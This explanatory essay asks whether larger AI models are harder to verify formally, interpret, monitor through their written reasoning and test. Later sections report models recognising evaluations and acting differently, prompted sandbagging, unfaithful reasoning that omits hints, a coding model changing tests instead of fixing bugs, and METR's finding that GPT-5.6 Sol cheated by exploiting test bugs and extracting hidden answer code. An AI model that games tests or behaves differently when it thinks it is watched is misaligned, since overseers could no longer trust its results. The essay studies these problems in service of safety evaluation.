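Size can make a network harder to verify when other conditions stay the same. In one comparison, the verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 tasks. It ran out of time on 658 tasks for an image classifier and on 1,433 for a wider version of the same classifier. But width made almost no difference in a pair of networks trained for larger pixel changes, where it ran out of time on 134 tasks for one and 132 for the other.

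Nothing here suggests that proof stops working at a particular parameter count. The work rises steeply with the number of undecided units, since ten more can multiply the cases by about 1,000. To a user with a fixed time limit, this smooth growth looks like a threshold.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then tends to perform worse. In the comparison above, the narrower classifier labelled 83.5 per cent of images correctly, and for 66 per cent the verifier also proved that small pixel changes couldn't alter the label. Its counterpart for larger pixel changes labelled only 57.2 per cent correctly, and for 35.5 per cent the verifier also proved that those changes couldn't alter the label.

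### Proofs about transformers

Language models use the transformer design, whose outputs are harder to bound than those of a network of simple on-off units. Its attention layers calculate how much each part of the input should influence each other part. They do this by multiplying together quantities that vary with the input and taking exponentials, so splitting units into on and off cases isn't enough.

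The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and GPT-3 has more than two million times as many parameters. Even on these small models, the winner proved only 123 of the 200 properties. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but there is reason to doubt this result. The benchmark's designers had already removed most cases with a known counterexample, so a tool that answered "proved" without checking anything would get almost full marks. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

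Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Unlike the results about the seL4 kernel, most of the tools' results don't come with a proof that a small independent program can check. The organisers hope to require one eventually.

Researchers are trying to tighten the bounds on attention, for example in *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026). *BlockCert* (2025) applies its method to a larger model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. The method certifies the model in pieces, called blocks, and combines the results.

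Combining the checks on individual blocks requires a limit on how much each block can magnify an error from the one before. If each of 20 blocks could double an error, a small error at the start could become about a million times larger. *BlockCert* assumes such a limit and measures the errors on a set of sample prompts, so its results aren't guaranteed to hold for every possible input.

A weaker kind of guarantee covers most inputs rather than all of them. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) is one paper on such guarantees. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool whose probabilistic method copes better with large networks than its exact methods do. But a guarantee about most inputs depends on where the inputs come from, as does the evidence from tests that find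 no failures.

Developers can also verify a small network that screens text before it reaches a larger model. One competition benchmark includes such networks for questions to medical chatbots and for questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units uses them to sort the sentence into one of two classes. The property to verify is that rewordings of a sentence stay in the same class.

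Two tools settled all 1,080 tasks and found counterexamples to 662 of them. However, each region is a box around the numbers for the rewordings, and some points in it may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also covers only the small network, so if the language model converts a dangerous question into the wrong numbers, the filter can work exactly as proved and still let the question through.

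### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their programme has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows the AI system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of harm. The verifier does not have to analyse billions of parameters if it can check a plan the system produces before anyone acts on it.

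Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects to several parts of this. He maintains a popular tool for testing programs and says he likes formal verification, but he thinks its supporters claim too much. His first objection is that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Nothing in the 2026 competition contradicts this.

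He also objects that proofs often treat a network's numbers as exact, whereas computers round them. A computer that rounds to three significant digits at each step gets 100 when it adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. A property proved for exact arithmetic may therefore not hold when the network runs.

The competition's organisers faced this problem when tools returned counterexamples very close to the boundary of a property. They recomputed every output with one fixed version of the software and separately labelled counterexamples that worked only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues concede that this makes the results repeatable but doesn't settle what the right answer is in these cases. Some verifiers allow for rounding. Kaulen and colleagues list one, PyRAT, that widens its bounds to include rounding errors. Larger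 networks do more arithmetic, which leaves more room for error, but rounding is an engineering problem that affects networks of every size.

Hatfield-Dodds's objection to the world model is more serious. Someone still has to show that the model is accurate enough, so he thinks the programme moves the problem without solving it. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

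One of his examples is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA-synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Such a proof would need a theory of what any DNA sequence does in the body, and biologists don't have one. The size of the AI model is irrelevant, because the proof would need the same theory even if a ten-line program controlled the machine.

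A supporter can reply that an explicit world model at least lets other people challenge its assumptions. The proofs about seL4 also assume that the processor works as described in its manual. But there is no comparable specification for the human body. The programme is therefore most plausible for systems in well-understood surroundings, such as a chip or a power grid.

Hatfield-Dodds is more sympathetic to using AI to write ordinary software with proofs, although he doubts that such software could replace machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. This part of the programme has looked better since 2024 because the cost of proofs has fallen considerably. AI can also help to build verifiers. Two people used Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, for two months to build Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition with no incorrect answers.

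### Proving a guard and leaving the model alone

Engineers can verify a simple device that can overrule a large network instead of verifying the network itself. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of automatic emergency braking, which the United States will require on new cars by September 2029. A neural network can drive the car, while a radar and a few lines of conventional code apply the brakes when a collision is close.

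If the car moves at speed v, brakes with deceleration a and takes time t to react, it needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 80 miles an hour (35.8 metres per second), with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, this is about 99 metres. An engineer can prove that a guard which brakes at that distance will prevent a collision with a stationary object, as long as the radar detects the object and the road has enough grip. The network could grow from ten million parameters to ten billion and the guard would need no new proof.

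Simple guards are crude, though. An emergency brake may stop the car when the network was about to steer round the obstacle, and the sudden stop may cause a crash from behind. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a layer between the main network and the emergency brake. Suppose the main network sees a cardboard box on the road and decides to drive over it. A second, simpler network might classify the box only as a possible hazard and change lanes early, so the brake isn't needed. Nobody can prove much about the second network, but it only has to reduce how often the brake is needed, not guarantee safety.

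A guard also needs its own reliable information about the world, which the emergency brake gets from its radar. A guard that used the main network's picture of the road would fail whenever that picture was wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby are less hopeful about general-purpose language models, because the developer doesn't know where people will use them and so can't list the hazards. They think developers can guard such models only weakly, for instance against breaking the law or damaging a company's reputation. Guards work better when the output has a formal meaning, as a program does, because a conventional verifier can then check it.

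The resources a guard needs therefore depend on the task and hardly at all on the number of parameters. Growth makes a model harder to guard indirectly, when people give a more capable model a task too broad for any simple rule to cover.

### Features and circuits

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's mechanism without first choosing a property to prove. They can't easily do this by looking at one unit at a time, because a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have units.

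For example, two numbers can represent three concepts if each concept has its own direction, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are evenly spaced around a circle. Neither number stands for a single concept, but anyone who knows the three directions can tell which concept is present, as long as only one is present at a time.

Researchers call a direction like this a feature when it corresponds to something recognisable, such as a place or a type of programming error. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a task. The induction heads that help a model repeat a name are part of a small circuit.

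To find features, researchers often train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It represents a layer's activity using a few features from a very large dictionary, then tries to reconstruct the original activity from them. Training rewards accurate reconstructions that use few features. To name a feature, the researchers read the passages of text that activate it most strongly.

### How much researchers have explained

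Explanations of small models can be nearly complete. For the modular-addition network, researchers worked out how it computes its answers and could test their explanation on every input. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the smallest GPT-2, with about 124 million parameters, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Those heads alone reproduced about 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, which is a good result but covers only one type of sentence.

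Explanations of frontier models leave out much more. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of which had 34 million features. The reconstructions left up to 35 per cent of the variation in the layer's activity unexplained. The model could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them.

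In the same year, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's internal activity. When they replaced that activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the compute, so anyone studying the reconstruction alone would be studying a weaker model.

Anthropic researchers then traced circuits through all the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 2025 they reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the explanation captured only part of what the model was doing.

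These percentages measure different things, so they can't be read as a trend from small models to large ones. The small-model studies also focused on tasks researchers chose because they looked simple. Even so, researchers have explained nearly everything a tiny network does, but only scattered parts of what a frontier model does.

The difficulty seems to grow gradually. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary tends to include only concepts that are common enough in the data. As a rough rule, a concept that is ten times rarer needs a dictionary ten times larger. This makes it harder to check for dangerous behaviour, which may be very rare.

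Human time is also limited. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 280 working years to name 34 million features. Researchers use language models to write the names, but someone then has to check them.

### A small part of the model that people can read

A large model might still have a simpler description at a higher level, as a gas does. The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which looked for the part of a model's internal activity that the model can put into words.

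They measured how a small change in the activity at a middle layer affects the activity at the last layer, both for the current token and for later ones. If h is the activity at the middle layer, they calculated

J = the average of ∂h_final / ∂h

over 1,000 samples of text. Multiplying J by the current activity, and then applying the model's usual last step, gives a ranked list of words that this activity tends to make the model produce. The averaging matters because it picks out what the model could say in many contexts, and not only what it is about to say in this one.

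Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8". The list at the middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer to "6". For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in order before 49.

On 50 questions that needed an unstated middle step, such swaps changed the answer as predicted 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

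The readable part of the model's activity is small but has a large effect. Usually no more than about 25 words are strongly active at once, and together they never account for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity. In another test, the researchers split the activity for a middle step into a readable part and the remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer in 61 per cent of cases, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28 per cent. When they also stopped the remainder from influencing the readable part, swapping the remainder changed the answer in 6 per cent of cases.

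This result also affects how to interpret the sparse-autoencoder figures. If a tenth of the variation can carry most of the effect on an answer, we can't tell from the percentage alone whether the 35 per cent that an autoencoder misses is unimportant or contains exactly what an inspector needs.

Krakauer and colleagues require new explanatory variables for emergence, and a few dozen words that help to predict what billions of parameters will do could be such variables. These words are also evidence against Bloomfield and Rushby's view that language models have no model of the world at all, because "spider" is information about the world that the model worked out and then used.

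But the words don't predict everything the model does. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. It could also still detect an inserted French sentence. Anthropic says in its summary that most of what a model does, including using correct grammar and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve this readable part.

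An inspector who saw only the word "French" would therefore have made the wrong prediction about the next sentence. A bad habit might not show up in the list if the model carries it out as automatically as grammar. The method also covers only single-token concepts and gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues call it approximate and incomplete.

Even so, in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lists included "secretly" and "trick". Such words could give a safety team reason to look more closely, but their absence would not show that a model is safe.

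The computation the method needs rises smoothly with the computation needed to run the model, because the method uses one table of numbers per layer and a fixed set of text samples. Larger models were, if anything, easier to read. When researchers told models to think about something while copying an unrelated sentence, the right word tended to appear more often in the method's readings of the larger models. All of these models come from one company, so other large models may not be organised in the same way.

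### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so inspectors can read it without any special method. If a coding model writes that it can't fix a bug and will change the test instead, a reader can catch the problem before looking at the code. In a 2025 study, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that an automatic monitor caught far more of this kind of cheating when given the model's reasoning than when given only its actions.

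A model's written reasoning is not a full record of how it reached its answer. *The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 conference, cites an experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who added hints about the right answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Its written reasoning often described a different way of reaching the answer.

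A model's written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to reach an answer. A person can add 4 and 17 mentally but has to write down the steps of a long division. The model that worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 internally did not need to write down the intermediate results, 21 and 42. As models become able to do more computation between tokens, they may need to write less of it down.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* reported a decrease in monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning. As with the model's test scores, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether size is the cause.

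The work of checking a model's written reasoning depends on how long the reasoning is, not on how many parameters the model has. A person reading 250 words a minute needs over three hours for 50,000 words, so developers give most of the reading to other models. There is no known model size at which written reasoning stops being useful. It can gradually become less useful while the text looks as clear as before, and developers will notice only if they test how often the reasoning reveals what the model did.

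### Is looking inside necessary?

*The Open-Box Fallacy* argues that people expect too much from inspection. It accepts that knowing how a model works is useful evidence, but argues that this knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding whether anyone may use the model.

The argument that a model doesn't need to be checked from the inside relies on cases where someone can check its outputs independently. Hospitals, for example, don't need a theory of how a surgeon's brain makes decisions before they let the surgeon operate. They rely on exams, supervised practice, records of results, legal liability and the power to withdraw a licence.

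The argument that inspection isn't sufficient draws on a medical study by Basu and colleagues. Researchers could detect hazard information in a model's internal activity 53 percentage points more often than the model acted on it in its answers. Someone who found that the model represented the danger might have wrongly concluded that it would warn the patient. Even a completely understood model could also be a bad choice for a hospital with no plan for noticing its mistakes.

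*The Open-Box Fallacy* would instead approve each use of a model separately, on six conditions:

- most requests fall within the approved use
- someone can check the outputs
- someone monitors the results after release
- a named person or organisation is responsible
- people affected by a decision can appeal
- there is a procedure for withdrawing approval

A use must meet all six conditions to get approval. A diagnostic tool that met five would average 83 per cent, but the hospital couldn't use it if nobody monitored its results. Few products seem likely to pass. The paper cites a review in which only 9 per cent of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States included a plan to study the device after release.

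None of these conditions involves the model's size, and neither does the argument that inspection isn't sufficient. In 2017, for example, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulation of an old computer chip with about 3,500 transistors. Engineers already knew how the chip processed information, but the methods didn't reveal it, even though Jonas and Kording could record every transistor at every moment.

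The comparison with surgeons is weaker. Surgeons are people, and hospitals have long experience of how people behave when nobody is watching. A surgeon's mistake also affects one patient at a time, whereas a fault in a model is present in every copy. And some outputs are hard to check from outside. A proof assistant can confirm a mathematical proof in minutes, but a company that follows a model's advice on a ten-year investment may not find out for years whether it was good. If the model's internal activity contained signs that it was misleading the company, inspecting it might be the only way to find out in time.

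## Do behavioural tests still work on large models?

A huge number of parameters doesn't in itself prevent behavioural tests from working, and most of what developers know about a finished model comes from these tests. But the results show how the model will behave in use only if the test inputs resemble real ones and the model behaves the same way in both settings. The tests also need tasks hard enough for the model to fail, or they can't show the limits of its abilities. When a company runs many copies at once, the results from testing one copy apply only if the other copies don't change what it does.

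### Failures too rare to appear in a test

If a system passes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 3/n rule still allows a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1.2 million failures over 1.2 billion uses. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1.2 billion would take 3.6 billion trials without a failure. The difficulty comes from the amount of use rather than the size of the system, as it does with aircraft software.

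Testers can learn more from each trial if they look at probabilities instead of single answers. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have one chance in 10,000 of answering it, and testers can measure that chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such probabilities to forecast failures. They had a model write 100,000 requests for harmful information about each of 19 dangerous substances. For each request, they calculated the probability that a Claude model would give a particular harmful answer.

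The riskiest request in a large set is usually riskier than the riskiest in a small set, and Jones and colleagues found that the increase follows a pattern. Each time the number of requests grows tenfold, −ln p for the riskiest request shrinks by roughly the same factor. They fitted this pattern to the ten riskiest requests in a small sample and extended it. If the factor were 3/4, for example, the forecast would look like this:

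| Number of requests | −ln p for the riskiest | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.012% |
| 10,000 | 6.75 | 0.12% |
| 100,000 | 5.06 | 0.63% |

Of the forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72 per cent were that close, and some misses were so large that the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest, was too low 72 per cent of the time.

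This is a big improvement on counting failures and finding none, but Jones and colleagues have checked it only for forecasts up to about a thousand times larger than the sample. Going from 900 requests to 1.2 billion is an increase of more than a million times. The method also assumes that the test requests and the real ones come from the same source, but people who want to misuse a model will change their requests when the first ones fail.

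Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied what happens when someone sends a model the same request repeatedly. They used 313 harmful requests with no tricks in the wording. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6 per cent of them harmfully. After 10,000 tries at each request, it had answered 74 per cent of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

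Llama-3.2-1B, a model from the same company with about an eighth of the parameters, did worse than Llama-3.1-8B on both measures, at 16.6 and 99.5 per cent. These rare failures therefore do not first appear when a model gets big.

Asking 10,000 times takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate the same probability with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common, sample from the altered model, and then correct for the alteration. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 in the real model and 0.2 in the altered one. In 500 samples from the altered model, it appears about 100 times. Each appearance is given a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so the 100 appearances add up to 0.05. Dividing by the 500 samples gives 0.0001, the probability in the real model. Five hundred samples from the real model would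 most likely contain no harmful answer. In their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting harmful answers from the real model.

They also found that innocuous rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to a slightly different wording, and testers need a representative sample of the ways people ask.

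### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has millions of users has a sample of real conversations to test a new model on. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. An automatic grader then counted several kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same grader on its real conversations to see how well the earlier counts had predicted its behaviour.

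Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replays predicted the direction 84 per cent of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that earlier models handled badly, cover only the categories of disallowed content. In those categories, the usual tests were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the replays.

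The correlation overstates how well the replays predict misbehaviour, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A simple baseline is to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The replays were more accurate than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but no more accurate on average. They were more useful where the rate of misbehaviour changed a lot, beating the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories with a large change.

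The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can reduce. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

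Replays will usually miss very rare failures. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has about a 10 per cent chance of containing it. Old conversations also can't show how people will use an ability that no earlier model had. A more capable model is harder to test partly because its users may give it work that nobody gave the last one.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

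Replays also have the advantage of not looking like tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models by asking them which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333).

They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a more test-like rating than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored highest in its series.

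A model's score for telling tests from real use depends partly on how researchers measure it. One model may do well on a question that another answers at close to chance. About 11 per cent of the variation in ratings came from which model had written the real-use transcripts, and all the models tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. Li and colleagues corrected for both effects, which earlier researchers had not done.

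OpenAI's own tests were much easier to spot than the replays. Williams and colleagues gave finished transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2, which classified at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests. It also classified 5.38 per cent of real conversations as tests, and a similar share of replays. The traditional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

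Some studies test whether a model can recognise a test by asking it directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) criticises this method because a model that can spot a test when asked may not have noticed while it was taking one. The alternative is to look for remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning. Such remarks appeared in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples from Williams and colleagues' alignment tests, which look for deception and cheating, compared with 0.018 per cent of samples from real conversations.

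But a model can also recognise that it is being tested without saying so in its output. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six open models with between 7 billion and 49 billion parameters. In every model, they found a direction in that activity that separated test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which prompts would produce such a sign, with correlations always below 0.19. A tester who finds no remarks about testing therefore can't conclude that the model didn't recognise the test.

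### Is size the cause?

If larger models are better at spotting tests, tests could gradually become less reliable as models grow. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) claimed that larger models are better at this. It reported that, across 15 models with between 270 million and 70 billion parameters, the internal signal of recognising a test grows with model size along a smooth curve called a power law.

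The study's evidence for a general law was weak because every model family except Gemma 3 contributed only one or two sizes. The largest Gemma 3 model didn't fit that family's trend. The study also excluded the Qwen models from its main analysis because they might have seen test questions during training. In an appendix, it reported that awareness in those models did not increase with size.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested more sizes within each family and included Qwen. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorised test questions. The table gives the strength of the internal signal and how often each model was right when asked directly whether a text came from a test. Guessing would give 0.5 in both columns.

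| Model family | Parameters | Internal signal (AUROC) | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 0.61 |
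| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 0.51 |

As the models grew, the signal went up and down in Qwen and got weaker in Gemma 2. The strongest signal, 0.87, was in a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. The location of the strongest signal did change with size in the Qwen and Gemma models, moving from late layers in most of the smaller models to earlier layers in the largest.

These are all small models by current standards, so the trend may be different at the frontier. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a broader comparison covering 37 runs with open models, also found only a weak effect of size. AUROC rose by an average of about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, added between 0.05 and 0.17. At that rate for size, a gain of 0.17 would require about 270 times as many parameters.

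Changes within a single training run are even better evidence, because the number of parameters stays fixed. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported an experimental training run in which the share of test runs where the model remarked on being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Li and colleagues cite a similar rise, from 20 to 80 per cent, during Anthropic's training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Heidari and colleagues measured a smaller rise in Olmo3-32B, from 0.9 per cent after the first stage of training to 6.1 per cent after the last.

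Training seems to matter more than size, although very small models tend to be poor at the task. Frontier models have improved steadily from one release to the next, but developers also changed their training methods between releases, so we can't tell from this improvement which matters more.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

When a model recognises that it is being tested, the result is misleading only if the model behaves differently because of it. Most students know when they are sitting an exam, and the exam still shows whether they can do algebra. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it.

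A made-up example shows how much the last of these matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of cases when it hasn't recognised a test and in 1 per cent when it has. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, the measured rate is

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.2%.

If further training leads the model to recognise four-fifths of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls to 1.8 per cent. The developer would see a drop of more than half, but users would notice no improvement. If recognising a test had no effect on the model's behaviour, the measured rate and the rate in ordinary use would both be 5 per cent, and the test would be accurate.

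Researchers have found that changing a model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which Schoen and colleagues inserted remarks about testing into models' written reasoning or removed them, which changed how often the models took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem instead altered the models' internal signal of this awareness. That changed safety-related behaviour too, but the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. Li and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported similar effects in its own models, most recently in 2026.

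The clearest effect comes from an artificial setting. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used prompts that led models to reason about the test and then give worse answers. Replacing that reasoning with ordinary reasoning restored the correct answer in 2,402 of 2,419 cases. This shows that models can underperform on purpose, but not how often they do so without prompts designed to cause it.

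However, a model that is good at recognising tests does not necessarily game them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that remarking that they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. It also cites a study in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling that reaction varied independently.

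Aranguri and Bloom found that models which mention being tested often behave more safely, but this correlation is weak evidence that awareness of the test causes the safer behaviour. An obviously dangerous request is both easier to recognise as a test and easier to refuse, so awareness and refusal could occur together even if awareness had no effect.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has detected that nobody will get hurt. Testers therefore can't just add a safety margin on the assumption that the model will behave somewhat worse in real use.

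Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic document according to which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment. The behavioural tests had run normally and produced results, but the model so often remarked on being tested that the evaluator considered those results unreliable.

One of the two main ways to repair such a test is to make it look more like real use, as replays do. This is hardest for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the systems' responses. At first, a third model asked to pick out the real transcript chose the imitation only 11.6 per cent of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original conversation, a copy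 of the code and records of past responses, this rose to 49.5 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing.

The other approach is to suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. They could confirm that the difference had gone because they knew what it was, but with an ordinary model nobody knows in advance what difference to look for.

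### Volkswagen's test detector

A system can recognise a test without being large or intelligent. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The software used simple signs, such as the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody needs to turn when a car is on test rollers. When it detected a test, it ran the pollution controls fully. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

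The laboratory test was useless for these cars, but other checks worked. Researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in cars and drove them on ordinary roads, which is similar to testing a model on real conversations. Other researchers later found the detection rules in the engine software. People had written those rules for a purpose, so investigators could also look for emails, question engineers and bring charges.

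When a model learns to recognise tests without anyone asking it to, there is no line of code to find and no engineer who knows the rule. The developer may be as surprised as the regulator, so penalties for deliberate cheating would not prevent it. Researchers can find a direction in the model's activity that correlates with being tested, but Heidari and colleagues' weak correlations suggest that this is far less informative than reading a line of code such as "if the steering wheel doesn't move".

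The learned version has a weakness that helps testers, because the model has to recognise tests from whatever clues it picked up in training. Volkswagen's engineers knew the official test procedure and could write rules to match it. A model sometimes mistakes real users for testers, and it has no fixed procedure to match if testers keep changing their methods.

These differences come from how each system got its detector, not from its size. Volkswagen could have written the same rules for a very large program, and even the smallest Qwen model has some internal signal that distinguishes tests from real use. Size matters indirectly if it makes a model better at noticing subtle clues, but the evidence for that is mixed so far.

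### When the test runs out of hard tasks

A test can be too easy to measure a model's ability, even if the model takes it honestly. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time, not how long the model can keep working.

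METR got three very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated. It exploited bugs in the test or used methods that the task didn't allow. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
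|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it properly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Counting the cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding those attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that the estimate most depends on. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

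The estimates are also uncertain because METR has few tasks that take a person longer than 16 hours, and it doesn't trust measurements above that. If a model can do nearly all the tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of them, and scoring two or three differently can change it a lot.

When models get full marks on a test, testers can write harder tasks, as a school would for its pupils. This is getting more expensive, because to find out how long a 200-hour task takes a person, somebody has to spend about 200 hours on it or guess. The difficulty of testing depends on the model's ability, however the developer achieved it, and doesn't start at a particular parameter count.

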